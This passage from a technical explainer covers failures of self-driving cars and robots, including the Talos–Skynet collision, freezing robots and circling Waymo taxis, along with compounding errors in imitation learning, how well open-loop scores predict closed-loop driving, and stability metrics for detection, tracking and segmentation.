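In another incident, Cornell's car Skynet waited behind a queue at an intersection where the first car was making no progress. It then pulled out to pass and met an oncoming car, soon followed by a second. DARPA staff had to pause the cars by radio. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007* describes a "bot jam" in which Cornell's car pulled out to pass stopped vehicles and then also froze.

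### The collision between Talos and Skynet

About four and a half hours into the race, Talos and Skynet collided at low speed. Researchers from both teams reconstructed it from the cars' records.

Skynet was turning into a junction with concrete barriers close on its right. Its software approximated the curved lane with straight lines, which left little room for the turn. It calculated a new path from scratch ten times a second. Slight variations in the laser data made the barriers appear to shift, so the path was feasible in one cycle and blocked in the next. Skynet braked whenever the path was blocked, usually recovered after one or two cycles, and stuttered through the turn.

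The software then assigned some sensor readings to the wrong object, and a nonexistent obstacle appeared in the lane. It disappeared after about two seconds, but by then Skynet had started a program for dealing with blocked roads. The next steps made matters worse:

1. Skynet reversed to get a better angle for the turn.
2. It tried the turn again, this time disregarding small obstacles. Small laser errors again made the path appear blocked.
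3. The program dropped the lane boundaries as a restriction, but still found no path.
4. It could not reverse again, because Cornell's team had allowed only one reversal to prevent "an infinite planner loop". Instead it started a timer, which would reset parts of the software if the car made no progress for several minutes.
5. Talos came up from behind and began to pass on the left. At that moment, a slight change in the sensor data made Skynet's path appear free, and Skynet drove forward.

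Talos's software did not predict this movement because it treated anything slower than 3 metres per second as stationary, and Skynet was moving at about 1.5 metres per second. MIT's team had set that threshold because stationary objects can seem to move as a car drives past them. Talos pulled in just ahead of Skynet to line up with the road, and began to slow down too late.

Skynet's planner, meanwhile, took no account of Talos because Talos was outside Skynet's lane boundary. A map-processing bug had made Talos's lane 3 metres too wide. Without the bug, Talos would have had to wait behind the vehicle following Skynet.

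Both cars finished the race with minor scratches. According to MIT Technology Review's *MIT comes in fourth at urban challenge plays by different rules* (2007), race officials did not determine which team was at fault.

Fletcher and colleagues name three main factors: errors in linking sensor readings to objects, failure to anticipate the other vehicle's intentions, and too much emphasis on lane limits relative to the distance to other vehicles. They say the stuttering contributed to the collision but did not directly cause it.

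The limit on reversing prevented an endless back-and-forth. But the car now stood in a junction, ready to move whenever the sensor data changed, and other drivers could not predict when it would move.

Most of the stuttering would have disappeared if Skynet had braked only when its path was blocked for three cycles in a row. With this rule, at 1.5 metres per second, the car would have moved an extra 45 centimetres before braking for a real obstacle. That may be acceptable at such a low speed, but less so with concrete barriers nearby. The rule would not have helped with the nonexistent obstacle, which lasted for about 20 cycles.

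### Robots that freeze in crowds

A robot can also get stuck among people who would let it through. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, call this the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner judges every path to be unsafe. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) adds that the robot then stands still or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

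This happens because the robot predicts each person's movement separately. Suppose three people are walking side by side towards a robot in a corridor 6 metres wide. Each takes up 0.6 metres, which leaves 4.2 metres free. Their paths are uncertain, so the robot widens the area it reserves for each person by 0.4 metres on each side for every second it looks ahead. Two seconds ahead, each area is 2.2 metres wide. The three together take up 6.6 metres, so there may be no gap left and the robot stops.

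Better sensors would not necessarily solve this, because most of the uncertainty is about what people will do next. People in a corridor react to one another and usually make room. The 2015 paper argues that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates this cooperation. Its model predicts how the robot and the people will move together, so a path can count as safe because the people nearby are likely to step aside. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues studied such cooperation in 488 runs through dense crowds. The obvious risk is that someone looking at a phone may not step aside.

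The program in *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians will walk, marks the area where the robot could freeze or get in their way, and steers the robot around it early. It also limits how sharply the robot turns, because the robot's sensors cover only part of its surroundings and a sudden turn could make it lose sight of people.

### Reciprocal avoidance

Robots that avoid one another can also oscillate. Suppose two delivery robots are approaching head-on and will meet in two seconds, by which time they need to be 1 metre apart sideways. Each predicts that the other will continue straight, so each starts moving to its right at 0.5 metres per second. In the next cycle, each detects that the other is moving aside fast enough to avoid a collision, so both go straight again, which puts them back on a collision course.

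In 2008, Jur van den Berg and colleagues proposed a solution called reciprocal velocity obstacles. Each robot calculates the velocity change that would avoid the collision if the other robot kept its velocity, then makes half of that change. In the example, each moves aside at 0.25 metres per second. In the next cycle, neither robot returns to its straight course, because each calculates that its half of the change is still needed.

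The method works only if the others do their half of the avoiding. A robot that meets a parked car or an inattentive pedestrian must do all of it. Two robots must also choose compatible sides to pass on, or they may repeatedly block each other, like two people in a corridor.

### Waymo cars that circled or stalled

Newer planners still stall. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) lists stalling as one of three important ways learned planners fail when they control a simulated car, along with driving towards predicted conflicts and changing speed abruptly.

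People have filmed several driverless taxis run by Waymo circling or standing still on public roads. The causes are mostly unknown.

In December 2024, a video showed an empty Waymo car repeatedly circling a roundabout. According to Futurism, the company did not say why, but said it had already released a software update that addressed the problem. The person who posted the video wrote that the car had done 37 laps and made them late. Waymo said nobody was on board, so the number may be a joke.

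In 2026, residents of a cul-de-sac in northwest Atlanta complained that Waymo cars kept driving in and circling. BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta*, which draws on a CBS News report, says that a dozen or more cars piled up there after residents put up a sign to slow traffic. BGR gives no explanation from Waymo. So many cars entering the same dead end suggests a problem with how Waymo's software chose routes, since one car misjudging its surroundings would not explain why the others came. The cars may have deadlocked by blocking one another's way out, but the article does not establish this.

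In March 2026, FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* reported that Waymo cars had repeatedly stopped while turning right at one intersection near Los Angeles. Other drivers had to go around them. The cause was unclear, and Waymo had not replied to the broadcaster's questions.

None of these reports is evidence of a perception failure. A car may circle a roundabout because its planned route includes the loop, because its map lacks the exit, because its planner keeps rejecting a safe gap, or because its detector reports an obstacle that does not exist. All four would look much the same on video. Several cars stopped at the same place in Culver City, so random sensor noise is an unlikely explanation. Perception could still be at fault, because a fixed object such as a reflective sign could cause the same error in every car that passes. To find the cause, investigators would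 need the car's record of its route, the objects it detected and the plans it rejected in each cycle.

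## When a system's actions change what it sees next

In a closed loop, a wrong steering command changes the car's position and therefore the camera's view of the road. If human drivers were rarely in that position when they recorded the training data, the software was trained on few similar images, and its next command is more likely to be wrong too.

Suppose a neural network has learned from recordings of human drivers to steer a car directly from camera images. The car is travelling at 15 metres per second on a straight road, with 0.8 metres between its wheels and the lane marking on each side. In the recordings, drivers almost always stayed within 0.3 metres of the lane centre. The values here are invented.

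| Time | Distance to the right of the lane centre | Network's response | Car's direction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | Steers slightly too far right | 1 degree to the right |
| 1.0 s | 0.26 m | Makes no correction, because the image still resembles normal driving | 1 degree to the right |
| 1.5 s | 0.39 m | Steers right, because the most similar training images come from right-hand bends | 3 degrees to the right |
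| 2.0 s | 0.79 m | Too late to stay in the lane | |

In an open-loop test, the first error would not affect the next image. That recorded image would again come from the lane centre, where the network usually steers correctly. Over two seconds at ten frames a second, the test might count one slightly wrong command in 20 frames.

### How fast errors can compound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) works out how quickly such errors can add up. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert's actions. The usual method treats the expert's recorded frames as independent examples, although the program's actions affect the frames it receives later.

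Let *e* be the probability that the program chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert encounters. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the car is outside its lane. Over *T* steps,

program's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + *e* × *T*²

For *T* = 100 and *e* = 0.001, the extra cost can be as high as 0.001 × 100² = 10. If each mistake affected only its own step, the extra cost would be at most 0.001 × 100 = 0.1.

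The figure of 10 is the worst case. An average risk of 0.001 per step over 100 steps could mean a 10 percent chance of a mistake at the first step and none afterwards. If the car never recovers from that mistake, one drive in ten has 100 costly steps, an average of 10 per drive. If the risk is the same at every step, the average is about 5.

The result assumes nothing about what the program does in situations the expert never encountered, so it must allow for the car never recovering. It also counts any difference from the expert as a mistake, which suits a choice between "brake" and "don't brake" better than a steering angle. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems reach this quadratic growth, so no better general limit is possible without further assumptions. But the limit is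 a worst case rather than a forecast, and at 1,000 steps it allows an extra cost of 1,000, the maximum possible over that many steps.

### Learning from the program's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert drives, and the program learns from the recording.
2. The program drives, and the expert labels each situation it gets into with the correct action.
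3. The developers add these examples to the earlier ones and train the program again on the whole set.
4. They repeat the second and third steps.

In the lane example, the second round would contain images from 0.4 metres off-centre, labelled "steer left".

This changes the limit because *e* now measures mistakes in situations the program itself encounters. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most

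*u* × *T* × *e*

If the expert can always return to the lane within three steps, *u* is about 3 and the limit is 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3. If one wrong action can send the car off a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the limit is 10 again.

DAgger does not guarantee the 0.3. The theorem for the full method adds a constant and requires more rounds of training as *u* and *T* grow. Its proof also relies on a strongly convex training loss, a condition that deep neural networks generally don't meet. *e* may also be higher than before, because the program has to learn a wider range of situations.

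Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart could fall off a track floating in space. A simple program updated the steering five times a second, using a low-resolution image of the game. Training the program on more laps by a human expert didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar and rarely showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the kart never fell off.

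In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the ordinary method often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert had always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings contained no examples of getting free, but DAgger's later rounds added such examples.

Letting a half-trained program steer a real car is dangerous, and labelling its mistakes takes an expert's time. A safer and easier substitute is to mount extra cameras pointing left and right, which provide images like those from a car that has turned off course. According to *LaWanle* (2026), most methods for improving end-to-end driving software after its initial training still use situations from recorded drives.

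### When feedback corrects errors

Feedback can also keep errors small, so an open-loop score can be too pessimistic. Suppose a car's steering halves its distance from the lane centre at each step, but also moves the car 5 centimetres too far to the right. The car settles 10 centimetres to the right of the centre, where each 5-centimetre correction cancels the new error. Adding up the same errors over 100 recorded frames would give an estimated drift of 5 metres.

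Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) note in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that the order of errors affects how well a car drives. If errors vary randomly from frame to frame, the car may swing slightly around its path and still drive well, but if they stay in one direction for a long time, it crashes.

Open-loop scores also often count valid alternatives to the recorded driving as errors, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). For example, a car that drives 1 metre per second slower than the recorded driver has a position error of 4 metres after four seconds, even if both speeds are safe.

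### Do open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving?

Researchers have tested this by scoring many driving programs both ways and calculating the correlation. A correlation of 0 means the two scores have no consistent relationship, and 1 means they match perfectly.

In their early study, Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, a driving simulator. They compared each network's average squared steering error on recorded drives with the share of simulated trips it completed. The correlation was only 0.39. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included disturbances, and to 0.77 when they included images from two side cameras. This fits the compounding-error explanation, because the additional images resemble what the car's camera records after a mistake.

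These figures cover only the half of the networks with the lowest open-loop error, and the networks controlled only the steering. Still, an average can hide serious failures, because a large error lasting a few frames in a turn barely changes it. Two networks had similar average steering errors, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

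Codevilla and colleagues also tried adding up errors over consecutive frames, but this did not improve the correlation, possibly because the frames still came from the expert's path. The test therefore could not include the situations that the errors would have caused.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, used longer CARLA routes and 82 variants of one network design. Two open-loop measures whose correlations had reached about 0.65 in the 2018 study had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score. Their own measure gives more weight to errors in frames where the network is uncertain. They estimate uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and comparing the outputs. The new measure's correlation with the driving score was 0.69, which leaves about half of the variation in scores unexplained.

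Newer open-loop tests check whether a plan is safe, not just how closely it matches a human's path. In NAVSIM, the software plans four seconds of driving from one recorded scene. A program then moves the car along this path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each term is between 0 and 1, so a car that leaves the road scores 0 regardless of the other terms.

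Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published NAVSIM scores with closed-loop driving scores from Bench2Drive.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | NAVSIM progress | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
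| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

The correlation between the two rankings is 0.90, but with only eight planners, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.5 to 0.98. The planners also differ in size, sensors and training data, and the same planner's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

The older measure, distance from the human's path, tracked the driving score much less closely. Wang, Jiang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 between the two across seven planners, but the correlation calculated from their published numbers is −0.14. Neither value differs reliably from zero.

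SafeDrive ranks third in NAVSIM but fifth in Bench2Drive, despite having the best collision score of all eight systems. Wang, Jiang and colleagues say it is too cautious and gets penalized for driving too slowly. Their data make this doubtful. SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both beat it in Bench2Drive. They also say that the version of Bench2Drive used here reports slow driving separately instead of lowering the driving score for it.

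They also suggest that small errors can compound through traffic. A car that drives slightly too slowly may miss a green light, wait for the next one and eventually run out of time. This "snowball effect" can happen without unfamiliar images, so corrections like those in DAgger would not necessarily prevent it. They did not test this possible mechanism.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, tried to include recovery from errors without running a full simulation. Their method, which became NAVSIM's second version, has two stages:

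1. The software plans four seconds of driving from a recorded scene, as before.
2. It plans again from artificial images of the same scene, which the researchers prepared in advance from positions up to 2 metres to either side of the human's path. Images from positions close to where the first plan ended count most.

Across 83 planners, the two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with the score in a closed-loop simulator, compared with 0.83 for a single-stage score. Distance from the human's path had almost no correlation with the simulator score. However, the researchers gave the planners the true positions of all objects, so these results cover planning errors but not missed detections or flicker.

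For detectors, open-loop scores may be more useful. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) tested 16 detectors with the same driving software in CARLA, and all the detection scores correlated strongly with driving results. This supports using the scores for rough comparisons between detectors. The effect of an error still depends on the tracker and planner, so the same detector could do worse in a car with different ones.

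Test scores are more weakly related to closed-loop driving for programs based on vision-language models, which process both images and text. In *DriveHierarchy* (2026), the rank correlation between the two was 0.664 for tests of basic scene perception, 0.596 for combining information about a scene, and 0.418 for more complex reasoning.

### Different tests called "closed-loop"

Some tests that researchers call "closed-loop" don't let the car's actions affect its later inputs. Rieken and Maurer (2020), in *A LiDAR-based real-time capable 3D Perception System for Automated Driving*, use the term for a test on recorded data. They process the correct list of objects and the perception software's list in the same way, then compare which objects matter for the current driving task. When the task is to follow traffic, for example, a missed car in the same lane counts, but one in a distant lane does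 not.

This approach is more informative than treating every missed object alike, but the recording cannot change in response to the planner's decisions. Rieken and Maurer therefore require a planner without memory, which decides from the current frame alone and so cannot carry an earlier mistake into its next decision. In this test, their software always identified the right vehicle to follow, but the result does not show how a car would behave after losing that vehicle for a second.

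Other tests do not fully close the loop. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies NAVSIM's first version as an open-loop test because the software plans only once and receives no feedback. In *Lao Siji* (2026), the AlpaSim simulator creates new camera images as the car moves through a reconstruction of a real scene, but the other road users repeat their recorded movements.

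| Test | Do the car's actions change its later images? | Do other vehicles react? |
|---|---|---|
| Rieken and Maurer | No | No |
| NAVSIM, first version | No | No |
| NAVSIM, second version | Partly, through images prepared in advance | Yes, by a simple rule |
| AlpaSim, as used in *Lao Siji* | Yes | No |
| Bench2Drive | Yes | Yes |

### What simulation adds and what it leaves out

In a simulator, developers can follow an error to a crash without hurting anyone. They can also create emergencies that are rare on real roads, and repeat a scene with one change, such as a longer gap in detection or a delayed command.

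The images are less reliable. CARLA's come from a game engine, and *LaWanle* warns that driving software can overfit to them and to the few scripted scenes. Reconstructions of real scenes look more realistic, but researchers may exclude the most difficult scenes. Cao and colleagues left out recordings with severe sensor problems, such as water droplets or flares, and reconstructions of poor visual quality. Rain and glare could cause long miss streaks, so a test without them may make detection look steadier than it is.

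Other road users are also hard to simulate. If they repeat recorded movements, a driver won't brake or swerve when the car being tested cuts in closely ahead. In the second version of NAVSIM, other vehicles adjust to that car by a fixed rule, but pedestrians still repeat their recorded movements. A simulated pedestrian therefore keeps walking even when a real one would step back from the approaching car or hesitate because it slowed down.

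Simulators also simplify physics, such as friction, momentum and uneven surfaces, as Aich and colleagues mention. CARLA, for example, does not simulate potholes or brick roads. The scores can cause problems too. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out that researchers calibrated common comfort limits on expert driving sampled ten times a second, and that earlier work had not checked whether the limits still measure the same thing in a closed-loop test.

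Most of the correlations above therefore compare an open-loop score with a simulation, not with driving on real roads. Aich and colleagues tested small remote-controlled vehicles. Their uncertainty-weighted error had the highest correlations on short, controlled routes. On longer outdoor routes, the ordinary error in steering and speed commands predicted the driving score better.

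## Measuring the temporal stability of detection, tracking and segmentation

Average precision treats a recording as a collection of separate images. Shuffling the frames would leave the score unchanged but make the recording unusable for tracking. Temporal stability metrics measure changes in output across frames that the scene does not explain. They are still open-loop tests, since they run on recorded data, but they can reveal flicker and jitter that average precision misses.

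### Three errors along one object's path

Zhang and Wang (2016), in *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking*, proposed an early score for boxes in video. They first match the detector's boxes to hand-labelled ones, which gives each object a series of hits and misses. They then add three errors, each averaged over all objects:

stability error = fragment error + centre-position error + scale-and-ratio error

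The fragment error counts how often an object's status changes from detected to missed or back. For an object that is present for *t* frames and changes status *f* times, it is

*f* / (*t* − 1)

The centre-position error measures how much a box wobbles around its object. In each frame, Zhang and Wang divide the horizontal offset by the width of the true box, and the vertical offset by its height:

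*e*ₓ = (detected centre − true centre) / true width

The error is the standard deviation of the horizontal offsets over the object's path plus the standard deviation of the vertical offsets. A constant offset has a standard deviation of zero, so it does not add to the error.

Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide, which corresponds to 0.6 metres. One detector always places the box 8 pixels too far to the right. Its offset is 0.2 in every frame, so its horizontal error is 0. A second detector alternates between 4 pixels too far left and 4 too far right. Its box is always closer to the true position, but its horizontal error is 0.1. If a program calculated the pedestrian's speed from two successive frames, a tenth of a second apart, the second detector's wobble would appear as sideways movement at a walking pace of 1.2 metres per second.

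The scale-and-ratio error does the same for the size and shape of the box:

scale = √(detected area / true area)

ratio = (detected width / detected height) / (true width / true height)

The scale and ratio error is the standard deviation of the scale plus that of the ratio. Zhang and Wang note that driver-assistance systems use the growth of a box to estimate the time to collision. If a box widens from 100 to 102 pixels in a tenth of a second, the estimate is 0.1 × 100 / 2 = 5 seconds. If one pixel of jitter makes the second width 101 or 103, the estimate becomes 10 or 3.3 seconds.

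### Ten frames with three misses

In the following example, a pedestrian is present for ten frames. H is a hit and M is a miss. The last column is based on the tracker from the earlier example, which confirms a track after three hits in a row and deletes it after five misses in a row.

| Detector | Frames 1 to 10 | Recall | Status changes | Fragment error | Planner first receives the pedestrian |
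|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered misses | H H H M H H M M H H | 70% | 4 | 4/9 = 0.44 | Frame 3 |
| Late start | M M M H H H H H H H | 70% | 1 | 1/9 = 0.11 | Frame 6 |
| Blind | M M M M M M M M M M | 0% | 0 | 0 | Never |

The first two detectors have the same recall, which is the share of frames in which the detector finds the object. Their fragment errors differ, but the detector with the lower error is worse for this planner. The tracker bridges both gaps in the first row, so the planner receives the pedestrian continuously from the third frame. With the late start, the planner first receives her three frames later, when the car in the earlier examples has travelled another 4.5 metres.

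The blind detector gets a perfect fragment error. Zhang and Wang intended this because they wanted to measure stability separately from accuracy, but it means the fragment error is useful only alongside recall and the time of first detection.

### The stability index for 3D detection

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, extended the idea to 3D boxes, which also have a depth and a heading. Their Stability Index compares the detector's outputs for one object at two moments half a second apart:

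1. The program matches the detector's boxes to the labelled object at both moments.
2. It moves both boxes into a shared coordinate system, so that the object's real movement drops out.
3. It compares position, size and heading separately. For each property, it makes the boxes identical in every other respect and measures how much they overlap, from 0 to 1. A heading change of 45 degrees or more scores 0.
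4. It compares the two confidence scores, relative to the range of scores that the detector normally gives.

The index is

stability index = confidence stability × (position + size + heading) / 3

Suppose a detector's scores usually span a range of 0.8, and its confidence in one car falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The confidence stability is 1 − 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.625. If the three overlaps are 0.85, 0.95 and 0.90, the index is 0.625 × 0.90 = 0.56.

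An object that is present at both moments but missed at either one scores 0, so a blind detector can no longer do well. In the ten-frame example, frames half a second apart form five pairs (1 and 6, 2 and 7, and so on). If every reported box is perfect, the scattered misses and the late start each give three pairs a score of 0, so both detectors score 0.4. If the second gap in the scattered pattern came one frame later, that detector would score 0.6, because the misses at frames 4 and 9 would fall in the same pair. The index therefore measures the order of misses only crudely.

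Wang, Meng and colleagues tested 11 detectors on the Waymo Open Dataset, a large public collection of driving recordings. The index, multiplied by 100, ranged from 80.5 to 84.9 for vehicles and from 62.0 to 74.7 for pedestrians. A detector that combined 16 frames scored 95.5 for objects within 30 metres but 83.2 for those beyond 50 metres.

Later scores apply similar ideas to other outputs. *DetAny4D* (2025) measures how much the centres and corners of 3D boxes vary over time. *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025) gives separate scores for moving and static objects in the output of occupancy networks, which divide the surroundings into small cubes and label each as free or occupied.

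Shan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Under Scrutiny*, score software that draws lane dividers and road edges while the car drives, instead of relying on a stored map. For each map element, they compare two frames:

stability = presence × (0.7 × position + 0.3 × shape)

Presence is 1 if the software reports the element in both frames or in neither, and 0.5 if it reports the element in only one. An element missed in both frames therefore gets the top score for presence, as it does under the fragment error.

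### How closely stability follows accuracy

The developers of these scores all argue that stability is largely separate from accuracy. Their evidence is weaker than their wording.

Zhang and Wang ran two detectors with eight combinations of post-processing on 16 videos, which gave 256 measurements. They describe the correlation between accuracy and each stability error as "relatively low", but show it only as a grid of shaded squares without numbers. The fragment error was only loosely related to the other two, which were more closely related to each other.

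Wang, Meng and colleagues find "no evident correlation" between their index and accuracy, but their published vehicle scores give a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Shan and colleagues call accuracy and stability largely independent across 42 models and variants. The scores for the 12 models in their main comparison give a correlation of about 0.6, although with so few models the true value could be anywhere from nearly 0 to almost 0.9.

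More accurate models therefore tend to be more stable, but TransFusion, which combines lidar with camera images, is an exception. For vehicles, it ranked first of the 11 detectors in accuracy but seventh in stability. Wang, Meng and colleagues suggest that the camera images improve accuracy but make exact 3D positions less certain.

Training can also improve one at the expense of the other. Wang, Meng and colleagues trained a detector called CenterPoint further, with a penalty whenever its errors for the same object differed between two inputs. The results for pedestrians were:

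| Version of CenterPoint | Accuracy | Stability index |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.50 | 68.40 |
| Penalty between two altered copies of one frame | 70.18 | 71.87 |
| Penalty between frames up to 16 apart | 67.82 | 73.14 |

The most stable version was less accurate than the original. Wang, Meng and colleagues suggest that an object's appearance can change considerably over longer intervals, so forcing the outputs to agree can reduce accuracy.

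Zhang and Wang found a similar pattern with simpler methods. A detector usually produces several overlapping boxes for an object and keeps the one with the highest score. Averaging the boxes instead improved both accuracy and stability. Smoothing the boxes with a tracker mainly improved stability, while copying detections into neighbouring frames mainly improved accuracy and also reduced the fragment error. The copying worked both forwards and backwards in time, so a moving car would have to wait for later frames to get the full benefit.

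### What tracking scores reward

Tracking scores also measure whether the software keeps treating an object as the same one. The simplest are counts of identity switches, where an object's track number changes, and fragmentations, where its track is interrupted and later resumes. Unlike these counts, Zhang and Wang's fragment error accounts for how long the object was in view.

Three common scores combine several kinds of error. Multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA) is

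MOTA = 1 − (misses + false alarms + identity switches) / true objects, counted in every frame

IDF1 matches each true object to at most one track for the whole recording, choosing the pairs that give the most correct frames:

IDF1 = 2 × correct frames / (frames of true objects + frames of tracks)

Higher order tracking accuracy (HOTA) gives detection and association equal weight:

HOTA = √(detection accuracy × association accuracy)

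Detection accuracy is the number of correct detections divided by the total of correct detections, misses and false alarms. Each correct detection pairs a true object with a track. Its association score is the number of frames in which the two match divided by the number in which either appears, and association accuracy is the average of these scores over all correct detections. The reported HOTA is an average over stricter and looser requirements for box overlap.

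Suppose a pedestrian is in view for 100 frames and the tracker produces no false alarms. It reports her in the first and last frames, and its boxes are perfect whenever it reports her.

| Error | Identity switches | Fragmentations | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New track number after frame 50 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Ten separate missed frames | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
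| One streak of ten missed frames | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

MOTA counts the identity switch as a single error in 100 frames, so it doesn't show how serious losing a track's history can be, as in the Tempe crash. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados, 2026) notes that detection errors can dominate MOTA.

The switch lowers IDF1 sharply because only one of the two tracks can be matched to the person. The score would be 0.50 whether her identity was lost in the second half of the path through one switch or several, as long as the longest correct track covered 50 frames. HOTA gives some credit for the other tracks.

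None of the three combined scores distinguishes ten scattered misses from ten in a row, which at ten frames a second last a full second. The number of fragmentations does distinguish them, but it is lower for the consecutive misses, which makes them look better.

Tracking scores also depend on the tracker, which can hide a detector's jitter by smoothing it. Wang, Meng and colleagues therefore argue for a separate stability index, and they see no clear relationship between their index and MOTA. But in their published scores for ten detectors, the two measures have a correlation of 0.95, so they rank those detectors in much the same way.

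### Trackers with similar scores and different behaviour

Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados tested seven trackers on recordings that a mobile robot made among pedestrians on a university campus. Every tracker received the same detections, so differences in the results came from the trackers. Their HOTA scores ranged only from 24.26 to 29.67 percent.

The researchers then looked at gaps in which the detector had lost a pedestrian. They counted a tracker as successful if it kept reporting the pedestrian under the same track number and in roughly the right place. After one second, SimpleTrack was still succeeding in 45.4 percent of gaps and the researchers' own tracker, PedRefTrack, in 37.0 percent. The other five trackers were below 1 percent, including CBMOT, although its HOTA of 26.51 percent was almost the same as SimpleTrack's 26.53 percent.

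The low results partly reflect how the researchers chose the settings. They tuned each tracker for the highest HOTA, and where they could adjust how long it coasted, they increased that time only until HOTA began to fall. A team that tunes for one overall score may therefore get a tracker that drops pedestrians early.

A tracker can also stop reporting a pedestrian while keeping her track in memory. During half-second detection gaps, the tracker Fast-Poly kept a valid output only about 0.2 percent of the time, but it gave the pedestrian her old track number in 78.9 percent of cases when detections returned. This preserves her history, but the planner receives no output for her during the gap.

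The trackers also differed in how soon they established a new track. Within 0.2 seconds of a pedestrian's first detection, Fast-Poly had started a stable track in 45.0 percent of cases, compared with 29.4 percent for PedRefTrack. By 0.4 seconds the two were almost equal. PedRefTrack requires more evidence before starting a track, and a slightly higher share of its reports was correct (41.3 percent, versus 39.8 percent for Fast-Poly).

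SimpleTrack did well in long gaps but ran slowly. On a small computer of the kind robots carry, it processed a median of 2.2 frames a second, while CBMOT processed 315. These speeds exclude the detector's running time. Even if SimpleTrack's tracks are steady, its output would often be too late for a robot that needs ten updates a second.

### Checks that need no labels

All the scores above need someone to label every object in every frame. In 2020, Daniel Kang and colleagues described a check that needs no such labels, called the flicker assertion. An assertion in software is a condition that should always hold, in this case that an object should not vanish and then return a moment later. A program follows the detector's boxes through a recording and flags each short gap with matching boxes before and after it.

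In the ten-frame example, the check flags both gaps in the scattered pattern. It flags nothing for the late start or the blind detector, because neither has a gap between two detections. It can also flag correct output, such as when a pedestrian walks behind a lamp post and reappears. Because the flag comes only after the object is detected again, it cannot warn the planner during the gap. The check is better suited to searching long recordings for frames to review.

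Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Temporal Object Detection from Robotic Perspectives*, also avoid labels. They assume that real objects move smoothly and do not appear for just a few frames. A tracker links the detector's boxes, and the program then calculates several measures, including:

- the total length of all tracks shorter than three frames, and of all those shorter than ten, relative to the length of the video
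- the share of missing frames within tracks
- the share of tracks with at least one missing frame

The second and third measures complement each other, because if 5 percent of frames are missing, the gaps might be spread across every track or concentrated in a few.

To measure jitter, Chen and colleagues apply a Fourier transform, which splits a box's movement into slow and fast oscillations. A pedestrian crossing the road produces mostly slow changes, while a trembling box produces fast ones. But a real sudden movement can also look like jitter, so the assumption that objects move smoothly is weakest in some of the situations that matter most. An object that the detector never finds has no track and doesn't affect any of the measures.

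### Label changes in segmented video

Segmentation software labels every pixel with a class such as "road" or "person". The simplest measure of flicker is the share of pixels whose label changes from one frame to the next. But if the camera moves, a pixel that showed the road may now show the kerb, so its label should change.

A better comparison first warps the old labels, moving them to where the same surfaces appear in the new frame. Warping can use optical flow, which estimates each pixel's movement from the images, or known geometry, meaning the measured depth of each point and the camera's position. Optical flow can follow moving objects but is often wrong at their edges. Known geometry works well for buildings and roads but puts a moving car's labels in the wrong place.

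*Neural Image Space Tessellation effect* (2026) uses such a comparison for changes in brightness in computer graphics. The equivalent for labels would be

flicker = valid pixels whose label differs from the warped old label / all valid pixels

A pixel is valid if the surface it shows was also within the frame of the previous image. Ideally, the calculation should also leave out surfaces that were in the frame but hidden, such as road that a passing van has just uncovered.

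Jamwal (2026), in *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion*, measured flicker in drone videos. In one scene of 20 frames, the share of pixels that changed label between successive frames was:

| Method | Pixels changing label |
|---|---|
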